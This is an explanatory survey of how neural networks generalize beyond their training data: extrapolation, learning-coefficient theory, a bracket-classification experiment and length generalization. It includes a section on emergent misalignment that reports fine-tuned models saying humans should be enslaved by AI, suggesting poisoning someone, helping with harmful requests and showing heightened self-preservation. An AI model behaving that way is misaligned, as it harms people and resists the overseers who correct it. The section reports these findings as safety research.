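*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a network that learns x² from inputs between −3 and 3. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so a ReLU network that fits well near the edge continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 this line gives 27, while the true value is 36. The error is (x − 3)², so it grows from 9 at x = 6 to 81 at x = 12. The network's last segment may be less steep, since x² reaches a slope of 6 only at the edge. A segment that joins the true values at 2 and 3 has a slope of 5 and gives 24 at x = 6.

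Networks with other kinds of units extrapolate differently. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that is common in transformers, flattens on one side. Fitting x² usually takes some units that rise to the left and others that rise to the right, so a GELU network can keep growing in both directions. Rocha and colleagues found that 14 of 15 GELU networks did so. One of their networks output about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

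Sigmoid units flatten at both extremes of their input, so the output of a sigmoid network must level off. The network that Rocha and colleagues trained leveled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although no training value exceeded 9. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) likewise finds that sigmoid networks approach a constant that depends heavily on the training data. A forecaster could have predicted that the output would level off, but could not easily have predicted the value it would reach.

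ReLU networks can also extrapolate correctly. The function |x| consists of two straight pieces, and a ReLU network trained on an interval containing the corner extends both with almost no error. A zigzag with fifty teeth also consists of straight pieces, but training data that cover only three teeth don't show where the others bend. Correct extrapolation therefore requires a network that can represent the true function and training data that contain all its bends.

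### Which architectures extrapolate on which tasks

When Xu and colleagues tested this, ReLU networks failed outside the training range on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They did well on linear functions and, with suitable training settings, on the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every direction from the origin.

A network needs varied training data to extrapolate even a linear function. The functions y = x and y = |x| are identical on positive inputs, and a ReLU network can represent both, so positive inputs alone can't determine which is correct. Xu and colleagues proved that their wide networks converge to the correct linear function as the training data grow, if the inputs cover every direction from the origin. In experiments, keeping one input constant or restricting inputs to one sign made the errors much larger. The red pixel in the cat and dog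 photos is one such constant input. Xu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts cause harm for a similar reason, because some combinations of features are missing from the data, as when camels appear only in deserts.

For tasks that aren't linear, they propose building the nonlinear step into the architecture, so that the trained parts have to learn only nearly linear ones. Their main examples are graph neural networks, which operate on points joined by links. Each point repeatedly collects information from its neighbours, and small ReLU networks process it. To find the shortest route to a point, a standard algorithm repeats the step

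distance to u = the minimum, over neighbours v, of (distance to v + length of the link from v to u).

If the architecture takes the minimum of the messages from neighbouring nodes, the ReLU networks only have to learn addition, which is linear. If it adds up the messages instead, as many designs do, the ReLU networks have to learn to take the minimum, which they can't extrapolate reliably. In the experiments, the version with a built-in minimum did better on graphs with unfamiliar structures and link lengths.

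Other researchers had already seen this design work on larger graphs, so the theory partly explains a known result. A newer prediction concerns the task of finding the largest number of links at any point in a graph. A network that takes a maximum should learn this from varied graphs, but the guarantee doesn't hold if the training graphs are all of a type such as rings, where each point has exactly two links. Errors were indeed higher after training on rings.

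Changing the inputs can have the same effect. In a simulation of objects moving under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave the network a precomputed term for each pair of objects, with distance already in the form used in the law of gravity. This added no information, but it left only linear steps to learn, and the network did better on unfamiliar masses and distances. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives a simpler example, the function sin(x). A network that receives sin(x) and cos(x) instead of x never has to extrapolate, because every x corresponds to a point on the same circle.

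In all these cases, someone must already know at least part of the form of the correct answer. Adding more nonlinearity can make extrapolation worse. When Xu and colleagues replaced ReLUs with units that square their input, two-layer networks extrapolated x² well, but four-layer networks did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers of x.

### Drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that the outputs of networks that process images or text often move towards a single constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is usually close to the *optimal constant solution*, the output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For squared error, the optimal constant solution is the average training label. For a classifier that outputs probabilities,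 it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

They tested this on eight datasets, with shifts such as blurred faces, sketches of objects and product reviews by new customers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the network's outputs generally came to the constant. The pattern appeared in both convolutional networks and transformers, and with three loss functions. Some networks also output an estimate of their own uncertainty, which rose as images became less familiar, so the outputs weren't simply shrinking to zero.

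The effect may be exaggerated for the product reviews, because the researchers kept only the new reviews that the network misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, which would by itself put these outputs closer to the constant.

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to training, which makes each layer respond strongly to a small set of patterns. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so their signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases, which don't depend on the input, mostly determine the output. When the researchers rotated digits or added noise to photographs, the signal in later layers did weaken. They also calculated the network's output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, and it was close to the optimal constant.

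Their mathematical analysis supports part of this explanation. It proves that the output of a simplified deep ReLU network is small if the signal at any layer has little or no component along one particular direction. The proof does not show that unfamiliar inputs produce such signals, which remains a hypothesis.

Outputs do not always drift toward the constant. Digits altered to fool the network produced stronger signals than normal ones, and the outputs moved away from the constant. In a network that estimated age from photographs of faces, blurring caused the expected drift, but scattered noisy pixels raised the estimated age. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. This is a reasonable after-the-fact explanation, but the drift hypothesis did not predict that noise would act differently from blur.

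### When to expect each pattern

Rocha and colleagues argue that the two findings are compatible because they concern different settings. They propose that straight-line growth occurs in networks with few inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalization. They give three reasons for drift in other settings, though none is sufficient as stated: classifiers convert their scores into probabilities, normalization limits the signals inside a network, and little besides the biases affects the output when inputs are distant and have many dimensions.

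Probabilities are bounded, but they can still move away from the class frequencies. Hein and colleagues proved, under a mild condition, that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU classifier nearly certain of one class. The scores for different classes follow lines with different slopes, so the gap between them keeps widening. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 88%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%.

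Layer normalization rescales the signals in a layer to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer keeps the average output of an infinitely wide network within a fixed limit, however extreme the input. The proof does not show that the output is near the optimal constant. Kang and colleagues also observed a similar weakening of signals in networks without normalization.

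The argument about distant inputs depends on what "distant" means. In a ReLU network without biases or normalization, doubling every input doubles the signal in every layer, so simply making an image brighter can't weaken it. The rotated digits and sketches that Kang and colleagues used are unfamiliar in another way, since their patterns change while the pixel values stay about as large as before. Their proof also limits the size of the inputs. The kind of unfamiliarity therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of inputs:

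| Change in the input | Network | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Values far larger than in training | ReLU or GELU, no normalization | A straight line, or near-certainty in a classifier |
| Values far larger than in training | Sigmoid units or layer normalization | A plateau whose height is hard to predict |
| Unfamiliar patterns, values of ordinary size | Deep image or text network | Often a drift towards the best constant guess |

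The last row is the least certain because it rests mainly on experiments. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet predict exactly when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

### What these patterns predict about error

The error on distant inputs depends on the true function there as well as on the straight line the network follows. Running a trained network on those inputs lets an engineer measure the line's slope, but not the error. If the function in the earlier example were x² up to 3 and 6x − 9 afterwards, the training data would be identical and the network would extrapolate almost perfectly.

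The theory predicts a specific error rate only when a classifier's output has drifted all the way to the constant, so that the input no longer affects its answer. With ten equally common classes, the classifier would then be wrong 90% of the time. Most real shifts probably leave a network's error rate somewhere between its normal level and this one, and the theory doesn't predict where.

Many failures occur without extreme inputs. Texan census records probably lie mostly within the range of Californian ones, so neither pattern would have predicted the income model's ten-point loss of accuracy. The straight-line theorem also doesn't cover every gap in the data. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) finds that if all the training data lie very far from the origin, a wide network extrapolates quadratically near the origin.

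Rocha and colleagues claim more broadly that a model generalizes out of distribution only if its internal procedure is equivalent to the process that generated the data. They mean exact correctness, and say that a model can be accurate without it, so the criterion is of little help in predicting how large an error will be. The sparser income model was only an approximation, but it transferred well to Texas.

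### Choosing a cautious default

Even a rough forecast of the output can help an engineer make failures less harmful. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural measurement of small proteins and tested them on larger ones. Adding layer normalization raised R² on the larger proteins from 0.31 to 0.50 and changed it little on the small ones. They note that a bounded output would be the wrong choice if the true trend kept rising.

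Where drift is likely, the engineer can choose what the network drifts towards. Kang and colleagues considered a program that earns 1 point for a correct label, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer. They trained a network to predict the points for each option. With ten equally common classes, the average for any fixed label is

0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (−4) = −3.5,

while declining always gives 0. A network that drifts towards these averages will therefore decline. On four datasets, such networks declined more often as images became less familiar, and they earned more points than ordinary classifiers. This is a weak comparison, since the ordinary classifiers had never seen an example where declining was the right answer. The researchers themselves say that better methods probably exist.

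Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found something similar in Llama 2, a language model they fine-tuned to answer trivia questions. When the fine-tuning data paired questions beyond the model's knowledge with "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that answer to other unfamiliar questions. Assigning the same number of "I don't know" labels to questions at random didn't have this effect. The test questions came from the same collection as the fine-tuning questions, so the experiment tested unfamiliar facts but not unfamiliar kinds of question.

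## Predicting which of several equally good solutions training will choose

An architecture limits how a network can behave far outside its training data, but it usually doesn't determine which of many rules the network will learn from those data. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) study a task with only two serious candidate rules, in which small transformers learn to classify strings of brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested. The rule "Nested" accepts a string if every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one and no opening bracket is left unmatched. The rule "Equal-Count" accepts any string with as many opening brackets as closing ones, in any order.

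| String | Nested | Equal-Count | Occurs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Accept | Accept | Yes |
| `(())((` | Reject | Reject | Yes |
| `))((` | Reject | Accept | No |

The training data leave out every string on which the two rules disagree, so a network can reach perfect accuracy with either. Nested classifies all the missing strings correctly, while Equal-Count gets them all wrong. Earlier experiments on this task found that separately trained networks cluster around the two rules. Predicting a network's OOD accuracy therefore means predicting which rule it will learn, which ID tests cannot help with.

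### Do networks favour simple rules?

Many researchers think that training tends to produce simple rules, a pattern called simplicity bias. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, offers one explanation. A network with 500,000 weights, trained on 50,000 images of digits, could learn countless functions that fit those images but fail on new ones, yet it seldom does. Skalse attributes this to the fact that many settings of the weights produce the same function, and simple functions have exponentially more settings than complicated ones. As a rough rule, each extra bit in a function's shortest description halves its share of the settings, so a function that takes ten more bits to describe is about a thousand times rarer. If training resembles picking at random among the settings that fit the data, it will usually find a simple function.

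Which solution has the shortest description depends on the language used, and this was Goodman's point about "grue". Skalse acknowledges that the evidence supports a bias toward simple functions under many measures of complexity but doesn't show which measure networks follow. For fully connected networks, Skalse guesses that it is close to the size of the smallest logic circuit that computes the function. Another candidate is the preference for few features that Aaronson and colleagues assume.

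Counting brackets seems simpler than checking their order, and most of Wang and Murfet's networks did learn Equal-Count. But some learned Nested, and an informal sense of simplicity isn't enough to calculate how many.

### Free energy and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed for over two decades, measures the simplicity of a solution by how precisely the weights must be set to reach it. This measure, called the learning coefficient, is the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve the remaining gap to the lowest loss, in the limit of small gaps.

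Suppose the loss exceeds its minimum by w_1² + w_2², where w_1 and w_2 are the distances of two weights from their best values. The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. Halving ε halves the area, so locating a setting in the disc takes one more bit, and the learning coefficient is 1. If the second weight doesn't affect the loss, the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Halving ε then adds half a bit, and the coefficient is 1/2. In general, d weights that all matter independently give a coefficient of d/2, and redundancy among the weights lowers it.

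The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all settings of the weights and gives more to those that fit the data. The free energy of a solution is minus the logarithm of the total belief in the settings around it, up to a constant that is the same for every solution. For a large number n of training examples,

free energy ≈ n · loss + learning coefficient · log n,

where the loss is the average per example and the logarithm is natural. The learner favours the solution with the lower free energy, and a difference of D corresponds to odds of e^D to 1.

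If two solutions have the same loss, their free energies differ only because of their learning coefficients. With 10,000 examples and coefficients that differ by 1, the difference is log 10,000, or about 9.2, so the odds in favour of the simpler solution are 10,000 to 1.

The simpler solution can also win when it fits the data slightly worse. Suppose its loss is 0.01 higher, so it gives the correct answers about 1% less probability, and its coefficient is 5 lower.

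| Training examples | Cost of the worse fit (0.01 · n) | Saving from simplicity (5 · log n) | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | Simpler |
| 4,200 | 42 | 41.7 | About even |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | More accurate |

The penalty for inaccuracy grows in proportion to n, but the less accurate solution's advantage grows only in proportion to log n, so with enough data the learner favours the accurate solution. Up to about 4,200 examples, it favours a solution that is measurably wrong even on the training distribution.

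### What the formula needs and what it omits

To use this formula, a forecaster must already know the candidate solutions. Researchers estimate a learning coefficient by starting from a trained network, moving its weights randomly around their trained values, and recording how much the loss rises. Researchers can do this for two bracket rules, but nobody has a list of the rules that a large language model might learn.

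The formula is also an approximation for large n. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that its errors may be very large with realistic amounts of data, because networks have so many weights. The odds in the examples above leave out the formula's smaller terms, so they are only illustrations.

A subtler problem is that the learning coefficient depends only on the training distribution. For example, in a linear classifier trained on the cat and dog photos whose top-left pixel is always red, raising the weight on that pixel and lowering the bias to match changes no training output, so all these settings lie in a single flat valley. They respond differently to a yellow pixel, but the learning coefficient can't be used to predict which one training will reach. That depends on the starting weights or a penalty on large weights.

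Engineers train networks by gradient descent, which isn't Bayesian. Wang and Murfet cite theoretical and experimental support for the idea that gradient descent finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour, but they call it a hypothesis.

### Switches that researchers measured or predicted

Some of the support comes from networks that switch solutions during training. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) describes an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) on transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input. These transformers can either generalise to new tasks or memorise the training tasks. They first approached the generalising solution, which had the lower estimated learning coefficient, and later converged on the memorising one. The table above shows the same order, with examples in place of training steps. The theory agrees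 with the observed sequence, but this is weaker evidence than a forecast of when the switch would happen. The experiment also shows that the simpler solution can be the better one out of distribution.

Wang and Murfet went further with the bracket task and tried to change which rule networks learn. Using 30 trained networks, some following each rule, they estimated how giving more weight to each training string would change each solution's learning coefficient. The estimates suggested that adding "almost nested" strings, which would be valid without two extra closing brackets at the end, should make Nested more complex. "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and for much of their length they have more closing than opening brackets. Adding those should make Equal-Count more complex. Both rules reject all of these strings, so the new data don't indicate which rule is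 right.

The researchers predicted that almost-nested strings would shift networks towards Equal-Count and almost-equal strings towards Nested. Then they trained 100 new networks on each dataset:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With more almost-nested strings | 0.4% |
| With more almost-equal strings | 49.7% |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction, and in the first, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. This advance prediction of OOD behaviour used only ID data, but it required a set of networks that had already learned each rule.

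However, the explanation behind the second prediction was wrong. Almost-equal strings were supposed to favour Nested by raising the learning coefficient of Equal-Count. Instead, Wang and Murfet found that the coefficient fell for both rules, and it still favoured Nested because it fell further for that rule. They suggest that the changes to the data were too large for their method, which assumes tiny ones. They also did not predict the size of either shift. The near-even split on the last dataset is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the formula. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 1 in the coefficient gives odds of 10,000 to 1, so the two coefficients would have to be almost equal to produce that split.

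Wang and Murfet also predicted how re-weighting the training text would affect a small language model's ability to continue phrases that appeared earlier in a passage, such as following "the" with "cat" after "the cat" has already appeared. Ignoring repeated phrases in training almost entirely prevented the circuit for this ability from forming, and giving them more weight made it form sooner. The direction of this effect is less informative, because anyone would expect a model to learn less of a pattern that training ignores.

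Other predictions of this kind have failed. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) studied which rules survive a language model's initial training and recorded every prediction under version control before the relevant data existed or before anyone had read them. It listed seven applicable results that would refute its claims, and two of them occurred.

### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Skalse argues that singular learning theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. A Bayesian learner's inductive bias depends on its prior over the weights and on which function each setting of the weights produces. The theory's main results hold for almost any choice of these, so they also apply to learners that generalize badly.

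Skalse considers a learner that fits a polynomial of degree 4. Its constant term is one weight, its coefficient of x is the product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five weights for x⁴. The constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both fit the single data point (1, 1). Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient because more changes to the weights leave it unaffected, even though most people would call the constant function simpler. If so, a low learning coefficient doesn't guarantee the kind of simplicity that makes generalization likely.

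Daniel Murfet, co-author of *Patterning*, was unsure that the coefficients in this example ranked as Skalse said, but agreed that one could build a learner where they did. The coefficient measures how hard it is to refine a solution within a particular network, which need not match the length of a function's description. Murfet thought the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than data can generalize at all, but said existing results were far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism.

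Part of the dispute was about how people had presented the theory. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* (Hoogland, 2023) linked complex singularities (points where many weight changes leave the loss unaffected) to fewer parameters, simpler functions and better generalization. Skalse objected that these links need further assumptions. Murfet defended the post's details but accepted that it could lead readers to believe the theory had solved the second question, and had met people who believed this.

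Liam Carroll called the polynomial example pathological and expected the learning coefficient to track ordinary simplicity in practice. Skalse agreed that it almost certainly does so in neural networks, but argued that, given this assumption, the bias towards simple functions explains generalization without the rest of singular learning theory. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied in a comment that Skalse's alternative also concerns models with redundant weights, and so could count as part of that theory.

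Skalse seems right that the general theorems don't identify the rule a network will learn from photographs or text. The bracket experiment avoids this limitation because Wang and Murfet measured the coefficients in actual networks, so their measurements reflect the architecture, which the theorems leave out. Both sides expected the theory to be more useful for understanding sudden changes during training than for explaining generalization as a whole.

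### Why the choice of solution matters for alignment

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment, or making an AI system try to do what people want, requires understanding how data shape a network's internal structure. Current alignment methods mostly work by choosing training data, such as examples of good behaviour or records of which answers people prefer. Because of underspecification, developers cannot rely on performance tests alone and need to know which computation a given dataset will produce.

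They use the free energy formula to make the stronger claim that a learner could favour a crude solution, as in the example with 4,200 samples, even if the data specify the right behaviour perfectly. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a solution that captures them may have a high learning coefficient, while a cruder solution may fit nearly all the training data with a lower one.

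The argument shows that this could happen, but nobody has measured the coefficient of an aligned solution in a large model. A crude solution is also not necessarily dangerous. If it has a higher loss, it makes extra errors on the training distribution, which enough ordinary testing could reveal. Equal losses are more troubling because in-distribution tests can't distinguish the solutions.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that trial and error has worked so far and may keep working. They answer with the history of steam engines, which people built by tinkering until higher pressures led to fatal accidents and made a theory of heat necessary. They also concede that the understanding they want may not be achievable.

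### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, an experiment on a language model used training data that fit both a narrow and a broad rule. Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data mentioned the flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model also said humans should be enslaved by AI and suggested poisoning an annoying husband. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

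The model gave such answers to 20% of a small set of selected questions and 5.9% of a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. Smaller models from the same company were less affected, and GPT-4o mini showed the effect only when asked to answer in code.

Control experiments narrowed down the cause. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, a model trained on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment. Neither did one trained on the insecure answers after the researchers changed the requests to ask for insecure code for teaching. The amount of data also mattered, since training on 500 distinct examples had little effect.

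Nobody is known to have predicted the result. Betley and colleagues found it by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. Before publishing, they asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results "highly surprising". This is better evidence than asking people afterwards, when they might claim to have expected the result. But the survey collected ratings of surprise rather than probabilities, and it doesn't show what the researchers would have predicted if asked an open question.

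Simplicity alone would not have clearly predicted the outcome. "Give harmful help" is a shorter rule than "give harmful help, but only with code", which favours the broad solution. But the narrow solution leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged, so one could equally call it the simpler change. Without a measure of simplicity chosen beforehand, either outcome would have seemed natural in hindsight.

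### Is the broad solution simpler?

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that the broad solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, judged by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, hoping to reach a narrower solution, but no schedule gave meaningfully better behaviour on other topics at a similar or lower training loss.

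The advantage of the broad solution seems to depend on the training method. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additions to them. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) instead adjusted all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. The model learned to write insecure code, but only about 0.1% of its answers to other questions were misaligned. If training favours the broad solution because it requires a smaller change to the weights, penalising large changes should have brought it back, but misalignment stayed below 1% and the model mostly lost the narrow skill as well. These were single runs on one model, but they count against the idea that the broad solution is simpler regardless of training method.

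Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the kind of flatness that would lower a learning coefficient in singular learning theory. Nadaf located directions inside an unmodified 14-billion-parameter model that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one, and measured how a loss rises along related directions in the weights. If these weight directions were unusually flat, the loss would rise more slowly than the square of the distance. Instead, it rose as the square, and the total curvature was about seven times that of a random set of directions. So, at least in this model, a change towards recklessness doesn't seem to have that kind of flatness.

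### Personas, distance and data format

A popular explanation is that models learn many kinds of speaker, or personas, from the text they first train on. On this account, bad answers are evidence of a malicious speaker, and fine-tuning on them strengthens that persona on every topic. This would explain why it made a difference when the insecure code was requested for a class. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation that grew stronger in four open models. Strengthening single features in an aligned model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. However, training on human-written documents that matched these features didn't reliably cause misalignment, while training on question-and-answer pairs made from the same documents did.

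Nadaf found similar causal evidence. Blocking the reckless-speaker directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, though it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. However, Nadaf did not reproduce the contrast that suggested the persona explanation. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the same code presented as teaching material.

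In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account and propose that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 user prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. Telling a model to act as an evil persona produced no such pattern.

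In their account, the format of the data also matters. Putting the same content into code instead of ordinary advice cut misalignment by about half on average. This fits the finding that bad medical, financial or sports advice tends to cause more misalignment than insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27% to 35% for models trained on such advice.

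The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method works. It describes groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides variation between individual prompts. It also comes from the best-performing layer of each model, although many other layers showed the same trend. The method can rank prompts by risk once someone knows that a dataset causes misalignment. Zhang and colleagues made similar predictions for individual questions and explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores, using only the model's internal response to each question before fine-tuning.

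### How stable is the phenomenon?

The overall rate of emergent misalignment is harder to predict because it varies with details that seem unimportant. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Models usually mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided most of the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to make misaligned models behave well again almost at once. However, the good and bad answers differed in length, and the quick recovery disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths.

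A plausible remedy, adding text about well-behaved AI to the initial training data, did not prevent misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). The paper compared four models whose initial training data differed in its text about AI. The model trained on the extra text behaved better at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice.

As of November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalization as still contested. It adds that the competing explanations come from different training setups, so nobody can test them against one another.

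### Forecasting what else will change

A theory of selection should also work for traits that nobody chose because they were already known to spread. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested this with 24 traits, such as cooperation, narcissism and caring about animals. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time and measured how much every other trait changed. Then they compared several ways of forecasting those changes:

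| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the actual changes |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Instructing the model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without access to the results | Up to 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' predictions about themselves | 0.24 |

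Claude's forecasts are the closest to a test of theory. In most conditions the researchers told Claude to assume a particular explanation, such as that models learn surface shortcuts like tone and length, or that they learn the simplest feature that fits the data. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, and no explanation did clearly better than letting Claude use its own judgement.

The second row suggests that much of the change has little to do with the trait in the training data. Fine-tuning one model on almost anything made it behave more as it had before the developer trained it as an assistant. Explaining emergent misalignment requires separating this general drift from the effect of the harmful examples.

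Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology. Training a model to claim that it is sentient increased its tendency towards self-preservation more than training any other harmless trait increased a harmful one. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some individual results may be due to chance. The most accurate forecasts came from repeating the fine-tuning on other models. This method requires no theory of why traits spread, but it only works if someone has already tried the training.

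## Predicting which tasks transformers fail at on longer inputs

Researchers have a theory meant to predict which tasks transformers will fail at when inputs get longer. It needs only a description of the task, so unlike repeating someone else's fine-tuning, it can be used for a task that nobody has tried. *Length generalization* means correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training, and networks achieve it on some tasks but not others. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, cite a 2021 experiment in which networks trained to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones at any size tested, from 50 million to 3 billion parameters.

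### How a transformer keeps track of order

A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single symbols, and keeps a list of numbers for each. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list by mixing in a weighted average over that token and the earlier ones, with weights that depend on the tokens' content. A small network then processes the result.

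Attention computes a weighted average, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so engineers usually add position encodings, which give the network each token's position. The simplest kind is a separate list of learned numbers for each position. If training inputs stop at 50 tokens, training never adjusts the numbers for position 51, and the network may fail on longer inputs just because those numbers are untrained. Researchers avoid this by starting each short training input at a random point in a longer window. Some experiments leave out position encodings, but the network still has some information about order because each position can attend only to earlier ones.

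### The RASP-L conjecture

RASP is a small programming language, designed in 2021, whose instructions correspond to operations a transformer can carry out. RASP-L is a version with strict limits on how a program may use positions. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectured that transformers are likely to length-generalize, meaning they keep working on inputs longer than those they were trained on, when a simple RASP-L program can solve the task. According to the summary of evidence in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), transformers length-generalized on counting, finding the most common token, sorting, and copying sequences without repeated tokens. They did not length-generalize on addition, copying in general, or parity (deciding whether a symbol occurs an even number of times), and nobody knew of a RASP-L program for any of these three tasks.

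*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that the existence of a short program doesn't make training likely to find it, because a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations together chaotically.

The conjecture was also weak as a forecasting tool because RASP-L lacked a complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task had no RASP-L program. A forecaster who searched for a program and found none could predict failure, but someone else might later find one.

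### A theorem about an idealized learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved the conjecture for an idealized learner that replaces gradient descent. For each length n, the learner starts with the transformers that can read up to n tokens, keeps those that give the right answer on every input of up to n/2 tokens, and selects one with nearly the lowest complexity score. The score adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty on attention that depends only on position.

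The theorem compares this learner's choices with a *limit transformer*, a mathematical object that has a fixed size but accepts inputs of any length. A limit transformer may use positions in only two ways. Its position encodings must repeat with a fixed period, which lets it tell odd positions from even ones. It may also use the distance between two positions, but that effect must vanish beyond a fixed distance. These rules allow it to pick out the previous token but not token 37.

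Huang and colleagues prove that two statements are equivalent:

- Some limit transformer of this kind performs the task at every length.
- The complexity scores of the learner's choices stay below a fixed limit as n grows, and beyond some length N₀ every choice is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens.

The argument from the first statement to the second resembles the one for finite classes in classical learning theory. A limit on the score leaves only finitely many algorithms the learner could be using. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some input length, and training on inputs of that length rules it out. Once training has ruled out all the wrong algorithms, only correct ones remain.

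Unlike a transformer trained in practice, this learner is trained on every input up to a given length, fits them all perfectly, and favors simple solutions by definition, whereas gradient descent is only hypothesized to favor them. Huang and colleagues offer some support for one part of the score by showing that standard starting weights tend to keep the penalty on position-based attention small in wide networks.

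The theorem's prediction also depends on its assumption about the data. In Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment, no training string distinguished the Nested rule from the Equal-Count rule. Limit transformers can express both, so the theorem doesn't predict which one a network will learn.

If no limit transformer performs the task, the learner either keeps failing or needs ever more complex networks as inputs get longer, and the theorem doesn't exclude the second possibility. Huang and colleagues can rule out reliable success only if test inputs can be arbitrarily longer than training inputs, instead of twice as long.

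### Programs that count

Limit transformers are awkward to work with, so Huang and colleagues use C-RASP, a language built on counting. At each position, a C-RASP program can check which symbol is there, count the positions so far that meet a condition, add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". The program has a fixed number of lines, however long the input. This one decides whether a string has more a's than b's:

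1. A = number of a's so far
2. B = number of b's so far
3. Accept if A is greater than B at the last position.

On the string `abbaa`, A takes the values 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and B takes the values 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, so the program accepts. A transformer can do the same with a procedure that doesn't depend on the input's length. It attends equally to all positions, averages to get the fraction of a's, and checks whether that exceeds the fraction of b's.

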